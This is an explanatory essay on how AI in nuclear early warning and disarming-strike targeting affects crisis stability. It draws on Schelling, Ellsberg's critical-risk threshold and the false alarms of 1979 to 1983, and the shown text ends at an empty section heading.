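# AI in nuclear attack warning and in planning disarming strikes, and what each does to crisis stability

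## Warning time, retaliation and the pressure to strike first

Nuclear early warning uses satellites and radar to detect and assess a missile attack after launch and before impact. States with nuclear weapons are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to early warning because software can sort sensor data faster than people can and might catch an error before it leads to mistaken retaliation. They also use AI to find, identify and track military targets, which can include an opponent's nuclear missiles. Good warning can keep a leader from responding to an attack that never happened. But if a state can target an opponent's missiles well, its leader may believe a first strike would succeed, or the opponent's leader may decide that waiting is too dangerous.

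In a 2025 paper on the problem published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer write that all nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI.

Strategic warning is intelligence that an enemy is preparing an attack, such as submarines putting to sea in unusual numbers. Unlike early warning, it comes before anything has been launched. Both kinds reach leaders through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, procedures and people that leaders rely on to learn of an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that American NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground,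 in the air and in space.

### Why a deterrent has to survive

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank, pointed out that a weapon deters only if it can still fire after the enemy has attacked it. Many Western writers in the 1950s had assumed that two states with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically. Retaliation by the nuclear forces that survive an enemy's first attack is called a second strike. A journalist had written that ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs could deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were at separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a crater, the chance of one of them surviving was about one in a million.

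In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), Albert Wohlstetter set out six hurdles for any retaliatory force. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms, survive the attack, allow leaders to make and transmit the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. An attacker can study all six and concentrate on the one the force is least likely to clear. AI in early warning mostly affects false alarms and the decision to retaliate, while AI in targeting affects whether the force survives.

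Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate effectively. Fear of such a strike can be enough to cause a war that neither side wants. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which examined whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into attacking. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In the paper's example, a householder with a gun meets a burglar with a gun. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same.

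Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first, because neither would gain by it or fears losing its forces by waiting. Schelling considered the balance stable only if neither side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. By this reasoning, which newcomers tend to find perverse, a missile that can hit only cities is fairly safe for both sides to own, since firing it first gains nothing, while a weapon that can find and hit missiles and bombers is dangerous.

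Schelling also showed why large forces are hard to disarm. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country owns 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200. If it owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. But this protection depends heavily on each attacking missile's chance of success. If that chance rose to 90 per cent, for instance because the attacker could locate the targets more precisely, fewer than 800 shots would cut the 800 missiles to 100.

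A government that doubts its nuclear forces would survive an attack can plan to use them before they are destroyed. One such plan, launch on warning, is to retaliate when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. SIPRI says Russia and the United States keep forces ready to do this. France has no such policy, and China and India, which have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, typically store warheads apart from launchers in peacetime. Those states would take longer to fire, which would give them more time to discover a mistake.

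### The half hour of an intercontinental attack

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes. American infrared satellites, most of which stay above the same part of the Earth, detect the heat within minutes of liftoff, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Analysts can use the plumes to estimate where the missiles came from, how many there are and roughly where they are heading.

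Once the engines stop, the bright plume disappears and the warheads coast through space. Radars take over, but they can't detect the warheads until they rise above the horizon, which may be ten minutes or more after launch on a flight over the Arctic. The United States has early-warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom. They measure each object's path, which gives a much better estimate of where it will land.

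American procedure calls for evidence of an attack from two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. The official term, according to the Congressional Research Service, is "dual phenomenology". The rule guards against faults that affect only one sensor, as in the Soviet satellite false alarm of 1983. It also delays confirmation, because radar can't provide evidence until minutes after the satellites do.

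Assessment overlaps with detection and radar confirmation. Software calculates trajectories, impact points and the time left, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases, while officers in the command centres judge whether the attack is real. They then brief the leader. If the leader decides to fire before impact, the order has to reach the crews, and the missiles have to leave their silos and get clear. Detection and radar confirmation take roughly fifteen minutes, and the order and launch take at least five. That leaves at most ten minutes, some of which are spent on the assessment and briefing. These figures vary with launch site and trajectory, but no realistic variation would extend the time available to an hour.

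Submarines can shorten the warning time further by launching from closer to the target. A ballistic missile needs half an hour to cover 10,000 kilometres but only about half as long to cover 3,000, and a submarine may be closer than that. Detection still takes the first few minutes, which leaves about ten minutes to confirm and assess the warning and decide what to do. A leader who insists on solid evidence may get it too late to launch anything. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan face short flight times even from land. Cortino and Murphy write that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre in flight, are harder to track and leave still less time for a decision.

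AI can speed up the analysis of warning data, but the missile's flight time stays the same. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sees a benefit in recognizing a launch sooner, since this could give the leader more time to think. SIPRI worries that faster systems will instead push officials to react faster. The same software could have either effect. If it saves two minutes, somebody still has to decide whether to use them to check the data again or to set an earlier deadline for launch.

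### A threshold for striking first

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, gave a short formula for how sure of an enemy attack a leader would have to be before striking first looked better than waiting. He called this threshold the "critical risk".

In a stripped-down version, count peace as a loss of zero. Let W be the loss to a country that waits and suffers the first blow, F the loss if it strikes first and absorbs whatever retaliation follows, and p the probability, in the leader's mind, that the enemy will strike. Waiting carries an expected loss of p × W. Striking costs F for certain. Striking therefore looks better when p × W is greater than F, which is to say when

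p > F/W.

Suppose W = 100 and F = 90. The threshold is 0.9, so a leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking first made sense. It is this high because the enemy's surviving forces could still do nearly as much damage as if the enemy had struck first. If new tools let the country find and destroy most of the forces that would have survived, and F falls to 30, the threshold drops to 0.3. A leader who thinks the enemy will probably not attack, but puts the chance at one in three, then has a reason to strike.

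The other country's figures, which also began at 100 and 90, change as well. An enemy strike would now also destroy most of its means of retaliation, and with them its hope of limiting the war or ending it on tolerable terms. If its W rises to 150, its threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6, even though it has bought nothing and made no threats. Its leaders can work out that their opponent is now more willing to strike, so their p rises, and the opponent can in turn work out that they are nervous.

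Ellsberg applied this reasoning to a question then under debate, whether to place American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have been useful in an American first strike and easy to destroy in a Soviet one. He judged that they would lower both countries' thresholds, whereas missiles on submarines would raise them. If retaliation is so certain that F equals W, the threshold reaches 1, and a leader would rather wait even when sure that the attack is coming.

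A low threshold also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Ellsberg warned that a first strike could then look like a rational response to very ambiguous signs, of the sort that any warning system occasionally produces. In a hypothetical severe crisis, the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 per cent, and the sensors catch 99 per cent of real attacks but raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet hours. If the alarm sounds, a real attack and a false alarm are equally likely, so p rises from 0.01 to 0.5. A leader with a threshold of 0.9 would wait, but one with a threshold of 0.3 would have grounds to fire, and if the alarm was false, that "retaliation" would be a first strike. A second, independent sensor of the same quality would return p to 0.01 if it stayed silent and raise it to 0.99 if it also sounded an alarm.

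So better warning affects p and the time a leader has to judge it, while better targeting affects F for the side that has it and W for the side that fears it. These effects overlap somewhat, because dependable warning also lets a country fire before its missiles are lost, which lowers its W and raises the attacker's F. This is a serious argument for launch on warning, but it holds only as long as the sensors are right.

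### Nervous sensors

Schelling came to doubt that better warning is always good when he tried to model the burglar story. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being the victim of one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack zero. Each side also has some fixed chance of attacking for no good reason, and both sides know these chances. Both hold back when the chance is 20 per cent on each side, and both attack when it passes 50 per cent on even one side, with no gradual spiral of fear in between.

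Schelling could produce a spiral between calm, rational players only by giving them imperfect warning systems. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft, or the reverse. With the same equipment, a side can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A government that fears attack will demand less proof before it responds, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival notices the increased danger and demands less proof too.

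Better warning equipment can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks for the same money. But Schelling noted that some improvements may leave both sides with more false alarms than before, if each side uses all of the improvement to react to fainter signals and keeps none as a margin of safety. He also pointed out that neither side can inspect how much evidence the other would require before acting, since that is largely a matter of how long people will wait in a future emergency. He suggested that the richer side might do well to pay for improvements to its opponent's alert system.

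An AI classifier used for attack warning has a threshold for how much evidence it needs before it reports a launch. A government can change that threshold in an afternoon, and a rival cannot observe the change.

### What the threshold leaves out

The formula treats a nuclear crisis as a choice between all-out attack and doing nothing, but leaders can also disperse their forces, raise the alert, call the other side or launch a limited strike. The formula also does not cover decisions made when enemy missiles are in the air, since firing then can save the country's own missiles but cannot stop the incoming ones.

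Setting the cost of peace at zero leaves out the case where a country is losing a conventional war, so that waiting is costly even if no nuclear attack comes. If that cost is L, the threshold becomes (F − L)/(W − L). With L = 20, W = 100 and F = 90, the threshold falls only slightly, from 0.9 to about 0.88. With F = 30, it falls from 0.3 to 0.125. Disarming tools, which lower F, and a losing war are therefore more dangerous together than the sum of their separate effects.

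Nobody knows F, either. A leader considering a disarming strike would have to trust an estimate that no one can test in advance, and would lose cities to retaliation if it was wrong. Horowitz stresses how much could go wrong, since the attacker has to track every mobile launcher (a missile-firing vehicle that survives by moving and hiding) at the same time, pass the positions to the weapons and hit the vehicles before they drive off. SIPRI likewise expects large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term and sees more danger for small ones, naming India, North Korea and Pakistan. On that view, an F of 30 is out of reach between the United States and Russia but perhaps conceivable against a small arsenal. However, the threatened side acts on its own estimate of W, which can rise because of tools that would fail in practice.

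Finally, people in a crisis do not calculate like this. Schelling, who liked formal models, wrote that a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room and which studies are finished. A horror of using nuclear weapons at all probably influences decisions more than any ratio. Ellsberg claimed only that his scheme was "a machine for asking useful questions", and it is useful for asking which of p, F and W a new AI system changes, and for which side.

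### One cycle from warning to targeting

If warning and targeting ran on separate technology, governments could build up the first and restrain the second. They mostly do not. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describe warning, decision support and adaptive targeting as one continuous cycle. (They use "strategic warning" for everything from signs of preparation to the detection of missiles in flight.)

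The cycle begins when satellites, radars or other intelligence sources detect a launch or unusual activity among an enemy's forces. The data go to decision-support systems, software that assembles information and proposes or ranks options for a human decision-maker. These systems combine the satellite and radar tracks with intelligence reports, filter out false alarms, and work out what each incoming missile threatens and when it will arrive. Targeting software then uses the results to revise its list of enemy targets. For example, it can lower the priority of a silo that is empty because it has just fired, or raise the priority of a launcher that has appeared in a new place. Officers review the changes and approve or reject them. After a strike, images of the damage are added to the same databases, and the software ranks the targets again.

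AI can be used at every stage because the stages share the same technical tasks. Software has to detect a faint object against a cluttered background and identify it, distinguishing a warhead from a decoy or a missile launcher from a timber lorry. It also has to match sightings of the same object made minutes apart, merge reports from different sensors, and predict where the object will be next. An engineer who improves any of these for early warning learns something useful for targeting. That knowledge only partly transfers, because a rising missile is very hot and its path follows the laws of motion, while a launcher's crew can park under trees, switch off the radio and put out dummies.

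Saltini and colleagues expect AI to serve mainly in warning and decision support, with adaptive targeting as a secondary but vital use. They think it highly likely that the United States has begun bringing AI into NC3. They acknowledge that much of this is inference, because significant parts of NC3 are classified and they worked from open literature, official documents and statements by US commanders. The primer is therefore more useful for understanding how these functions connect than for learning what anyone has installed. The connection by itself creates a problem for a rival, who can photograph a radar from space but cannot tell which target lists use its data.

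### Three kinds of software

In this debate, "AI" covers several technologies that fail in different ways. Rule-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert if a heat source is brighter than a set level and moves like a missile. Nuclear forces have relied on this type of automation since the 1960s. Engineers can read the rules and trace an error to its source, but the rules cover only the situations that someone anticipated.

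Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them. Given enough images with and without missile launchers, it finds patterns that separate them, including some that no one could have put into words. Horowitz points out that there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers of early-warning systems would have to train them on simulations. An enemy might also work out how to fool the system. Such software often gives a confidence score, which is easy to misread. A score of 0.97 may mean that a signal closely resembles the launches in the training data, but it does not mean that p is 0.97, because p also depends on how likely an attack was before the signal arrived.

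A large language model, a machine-learning system trained on text, can answer questions, summarise and write reports. It is most naturally suited to strategic warning and decision support, which rely on cables, intercepts and assessments. SIPRI warns that the wording of a summary can nudge a leader towards an alarming conclusion even when the system recommends nothing, and people readily overrate a system that converses well. This increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. A deadline of a few minutes makes that tendency harder to resist.

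SIPRI also separates systems that describe a situation from those that predict what will happen and those that recommend what to do. Prediction is the hardest to judge from outside because it covers two different tasks. One is computing where a missile will land, a physics problem that software handles well. The other is estimating whether a government intends to attack, which means inferring intent from actions, with few past cases to check the estimate against.

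## The false alarms of 1979 to 1983 and what better software would have changed

Early-warning systems raised serious false alarms in the United States in 1979 and 1980 and in the Soviet Union in 1983. Their computers ran rule-based software without machine learning. But investigators learned enough about the failures to allow a reasonable guess at which ones newer software would have caught and which it would have let through.

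### Test data on a live screen

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US-Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collects satellite and radar data and sends its results to other command posts. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed about 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the pattern looked like an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

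The missiles came from a simulated attack that got onto the live display while NORAD was testing new computers. Test software had passed into the live system and nobody could explain how, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, wrote after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

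*NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a collection of White House papers by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, includes the report that Defence Secretary Harold Brown sent to President Jimmy Carter. Some sensors sent data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, as well as to NORAD. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and SAC noticed signs that did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders but not the president, and the participants judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes,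 counting from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. (Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, a US Space Force article, writes that command centres notified the president and that nuclear forces began preparing to respond. The declassified papers contradict both claims.)

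Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole, because people had overruled the computer. But test data passed as real twice more within four months, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980 a radar computer took a simulated target for a real one, and on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognised both errors at once. On 6 March it helped that all users had been warned about the test 72 hours earlier. NORAD had asked for separate test computers before the November alarm, but the Air Force had lacked the money. NORAD eventually got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million, according to the congressional auditors' report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981).

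### A chip that turned zeros into twos

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed missiles from Soviet land bases, and a little later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the night for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

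The fault was in a communications unit, apparently in a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to confirm that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

Within minutes every command post concluded that the data were false. The sensors' direct feeds showed nothing. The numbers fluctuated in a way that they would not in a real attack, and SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different numbers. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to the Pentagon, NORAD's own displays never showed a launch. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

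On 6 June NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to look for the fault, and SAC received another false warning of attack. The bomber crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, so the diagnosis was only probable.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, since starting engines is many steps away from an attack, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The alarms they assessed came in relatively quiet weeks. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same errors could have gone further if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation.

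### Sunlight over Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed. The system gave the alarm a "high reliability" rating, according to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false.

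Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out a likely cause. The Soviet satellites viewed American missile fields from a very low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from below. That night, Cosmos 1382, the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line, so high clouds over Montana could have reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor. This is an inference, but it fits the fact that the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite a year later to watch the same fields from a very different angle.

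Petrov had much less to check the alarm against than the American officers had. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also doubted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But he decided after about five minutes, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), and Soviet radars could not have detected a missile from Montana until about fifteen minutes into its flight. The fact that they had detected nothing by then was hardly evidence of a false alarm. The small number of missiles was better evidence but not conclusive, because an attack could open with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts. Petrov later said that he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic.

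Horowitz believes nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Pavel Podvig, one of the three who reconstructed the alarm, disagrees. He told Korducki that the alert would have gone automatically to higher headquarters whatever Petrov did, and that Soviet leaders would have ordered a launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig knows the Soviet system unusually well, but in 2000 he and his co-authors had called the launch arrangements of 1983 unclear. The safest conclusion is that Petrov kept a false alert from reaching his superiors with an officer's endorsement.

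### Which errors software would have caught

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two ways AI could help. A classifier could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, and a fault detector could look for unusual sensor readings that suggest broken equipment.

The classifier could have helped in 1983 only if its training examples had included sunlight reflected at that angle. The alignment occurs near the equinox, and the satellites had joined the Soviet command system only that year, so a classifier trained before September would probably have reported launches, perhaps with great confidence. One trained afterwards could have done much better. Forden and colleagues note that Russian engineers later collected more than fifteen years of data on such natural effects and changed the system's hardware and software to filter them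 out. A fault detector would have found nothing wrong in 1983, since the sensor was working and the light was real.

Even a current classifier would struggle with the test data of 1979, because attack-warning software learns from simulations and would recognise a realistic one as an attack. A classifier reading NORAD's processed data would very likely have confirmed the attack, while one reading the satellites' raw data would have reported no launches, as the existing software did. Officers found the error by comparing the two sets of data, which took about a minute. A program could have compared them in a second, but a simple rule would have been enough for that.

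A fault detector would have been ideal in June 1980, and NORAD soon installed an old-fashioned one, the cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer treats the message as a long number, divides it by a fixed number using a special kind of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiving computer repeats the division. If its remainder differs, something altered the message on the way. The check cannot detect an error made before the sender's division, because the remainder would be correct for the false message. NORAD therefore also added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it, and a screen that showed its staff what they were sending to the other command posts, which they previously had no way of knowing.

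GAO considered the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, and blamed faulty procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. Machine learning looks more useful when sensors detect a real but ambiguous object. On 3 October 1979, for instance, a radar mistook a spent rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. A classifier that used speed and altitude might have recognised it, and American developers are working on software of this kind. It would have helped less on 15 March 1980, when a Soviet submarine exercise launched four real missiles and one seemed to be heading towards the United States, because only more tracking could show where that missile would land.

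### How often an alarm is real

Even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Let a be the expected number of real attacks in a year and f the expected number of false alarms, and suppose that the system never misses an attack. The share of alarms that are real is

a/(a + f).

If a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and the system gives one false alarm a year, the share of alarms that are real is 0.001/1.001, or about 0.1 per cent. Software that cuts false alarms to one a decade raises that share only to about 1 per cent. An officer who sees one alarm in ten years will probably take it far more seriously than one who sees an alarm every year, even though about 99 in 100 alarms are still false.

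During a crisis, a larger share of the alarms from the same equipment is real. Suppose a confrontation lasts a year and carries a 1 in 10 chance of attack. About 9 per cent of alarms are real with the old software and 50 per cent with the new. If the same danger is concentrated in a fortnight, false alarms have less time to occur, and the figures rise to about 72 and 96 per cent. These figures may be too high, because forces move and disperse in a crisis, creating more activity that sensors could mistake for an attack.

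Better warning software can make a mistaken strike more likely if a leader acts on Ellsberg's threshold, the probability of attack above which striking looks better than waiting. In the year-long crisis, an alarm from the old software raises the probability of attack to only 9 per cent, so a leader with a threshold of 30 per cent has no reason to strike. An alarm from the new software raises it to 50 per cent, which gives the same leader grounds to strike. The new software has roughly a 10 per cent chance of giving a false alarm that year, so a tenfold cut in false alarms has increased the chance of a mistaken strike from zero to almost one in ten. This holds only if the leader weighs the probability of attack before deciding. If a leader would panic at any alarm, fewer alarms are safer, and a leader with a threshold of 90 per cent would wait in both cases.

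Another remedy is to make waiting less dangerous, which raises the threshold for launching. After the June 1980 alarms, Odom sent his chief, Brzezinski, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, which urged investment in command systems that could survive a very large attack. The president could then respond when he chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". In Ellsberg's terms, this would reduce W, the loss from waiting.

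American officers also had a lot of practice at dismissing alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 on sensor readings and equipment changes, and another 78 on detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Only four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to the higher-level conference that includes the president. If the chance of attack were 1 in 1,000 per year, about one in 98,000 of the possible threats would have been real, and about one in 2,700 of the threat assessment conferences. Software that handled most of these cases would save much work but leave officers less used to finding errors.

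### What a second sensor adds

The American rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack can improve the reliability of warnings more than cutting false alarms tenfold would. Suppose that the satellites give one false alarm a year, and that radar detects every real attack but wrongly confirms one in 100 of the satellites' false alarms. Both sensors would then report the same false attack once a century on average. An alarm confirmed by both would be real 9 per cent of the time in peacetime and 91 per cent of the time in the year-long crisis.

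This benefit depends on the satellites' and radar's errors being independent. If one in ten of the satellites' false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false radar alarm, double false alarms happen about once every nine years and most of the benefit disappears.

| Warning system | Share of alarms that are real, peacetime (attack chance 1 in 1,000) | Share that are real, crisis year (attack chance 1 in 10) |
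|---|---|---|
| One sensor, one false alarm a year | 0.1% | 9% |
| One sensor, one false alarm a decade | 1% | 50% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 9% | 91% |
| Two sensors, one error in ten shared | 0.9% | 48% |

A single cause can produce several false warnings that seem to confirm each other. *C3I False Alarms*, a list on the website GlobalSecurity.org, records that on 25 December 1982 radio noise from the sun produced warnings at two Soviet radar sites, Sevastopol and Balkhash. In 1979, according to Smith, the simulation included launch messages from both satellites and radars, so anyone who looked only at NORAD's display would have thought that two kinds of sensor agreed. The separate data lines to SAC and the Pentagon gave the officers their independent evidence. AI could weaken that independence if a single model merges the satellite and radar data before anyone sees them, or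 if developers train separate classifiers on the same simulated attacks. Two such classifiers might agree because they share a mistake.

When a sensor that should have detected an attack reports nothing, that is useful evidence too. In June 1978 a computer error at one American radar set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference, the third that year. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, told Brzezinski that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because that radar was among the last in the warning sequence. Sensors earlier in the sequence should have detected an attack first, but they had reported nothing.

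### Too much trust and too little

Sensors showing no attack are useful only if somebody checks them. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task, giving some participants a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others none. Horowitz reports that participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, entirely reliable indicators. The equivalent in a warning centre would be confirming an attack because the software reports one, even though the direct feeds show nothing.

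In a 2024 experiment, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and greater knowledge reduced it. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to trained officers working under a deadline. The evidence on military users is more anecdotal. Horowitz cites the American Patriot air-defence batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, after their crews trusted the system's identification of friend and foe too much. Soldiers can also trust machines too little. In a survey he describes, troops who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities.

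Horowitz combines the two tendencies in a model of how trust changes over time. When a technology is new, people expect more of it than it can do, and automation bias is at its worst. Disappointments and accidents then reduce their trust while the technology keeps improving, so they trust it less than its performance warrants. With experience, their trust eventually matches its performance. In early warning, an officer with too much trust may endorse a false alarm, and one with too little may ignore software that has correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz thinks slightly too little trust may be useful in attack detection because it guards against automation bias.

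The model is a conceptual sketch, and Horowitz acknowledges that some technologies skip the early hype. It also relies on experience, but if the software gave one alarm a decade, many officers would finish their time in a warning centre without seeing one. They would have to learn from exercises, which would bring back the 1979 danger of test data entering live warning systems. That danger is manageable. The unit that has kept American test data apart from live systems since 1980 oversees about 150 tests and exercises a year, and Smith reports no such incident in any of them.

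Horowitz responds to the more alarming predictions by pointing out that militaries want their systems to work. They test equipment strictly and dislike giving up control of nuclear weapons, and the difficulty of validating AI is a major reason American forces have been slow to adopt it. He therefore doubts that militaries would fully automate early warning. American behaviour after the false alarms supports him. SAC told its duty officers that in most circumstances they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before sending crews to the bombers, and NORAD's commander took charge of releasing every outgoing warning.

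Warning systems could fail even when the militaries running them wanted them to work. GAO found that NORAD's computers were five years late and inadequate for the job, partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use a standard model over its protests. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring. Petrov believed that Soviet investigators had tried to blame him because they did not want to admit that the satellite system had gone into service too early.

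Horowitz also expects some countries to be more tempted by automation than others. A government confident that its forces would survive an attack has little reason to take risks with AI, while one that fears losing them may accept less reliable software if it is faster. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted. Such states also tend to have the low thresholds that make a false alarm most dangerous.

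## Machine learning in US missile-warning systems

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 reached the command posts, but analysts at the satellite ground stations discard most false signals before they get that far. In *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, Reim reports about 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch. Most are false tracks, in which software has joined sightings of something like sunlight glint or electronic noise into the path of a single object. American companies are applying machine learning to separate false signals from real ones, and the Pentagon wants to use it for nearly every step between a hot spot in a satellite image and a warning on a commander's screen.

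### From a hot spot to a warning

A 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, divides missile warning into three jobs. Detection means picking out an event against background noise, discrimination means working out whether it threatens anyone, and notification means telling the command centres. Hayes (2026) obtained the manual under freedom of information law and analyses it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Newer procedures may have replaced the manual, but these jobs remain.

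Detection software compares each new infrared image with what that part of the Earth normally looks like and flags anything unusually bright, which could be a rocket, a forest fire, sunlight on a cloud or the aurora. One image is rarely enough to identify the source, so the software links bright spots in successive images into possible tracks. A fire stays in place and a reflection shifts with the sun and the satellite, while a rocket climbs, gains speed and bends towards its target. Older programs check speed, shape and altitude separately against fixed limits, whereas a machine-learning filter can learn which combinations of these features real missiles produce.

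The next task is to join tracks from different sensors. One satellite gives only the direction of a rocket, so fixing its position takes two satellites at different angles. Software predicts where an object seen by one sensor should appear to another and looks for a match. This is easy with one missile, but there are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten tracks from one sensor with ten from another. Most are implausible, but a plausible wrong pairing can put a predicted impact point in the wrong place. The software also has to recognise duplicate reports. Hayes describes a network that sends each report by both a fast route and a slower one more likely to survive an attack, so the receiving centre must delete the second copy to avoid counting the report twice.

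Missiles launched close together are hard to count. If each pixel of a satellite's image covers a kilometre of ground, two missiles launched 500 metres apart appear as one bright spot. Software can test whether one missile or two would better explain the spot's shape and brightness. The count matters because officers use it to judge intent. Petrov dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles.

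Finally, the software gives each track a confidence score. Engineers can check these scores against ordinary launches, but not against nuclear attacks. If the scores are accurate, about nine in ten of the tracks that score 0.9 should turn out to be missiles.

Strategic Command acknowledged in the manual that operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them. It also wanted different settings for different users. Troops within range of a short-range missile have little time to take cover and lose little if the alarm is false, so regional warning is tuned for speed, even though this produces more false reports. Warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous, so a filter tuned for regional warning would suit it poorly, and vice versa.

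### Northrop Grumman's filter

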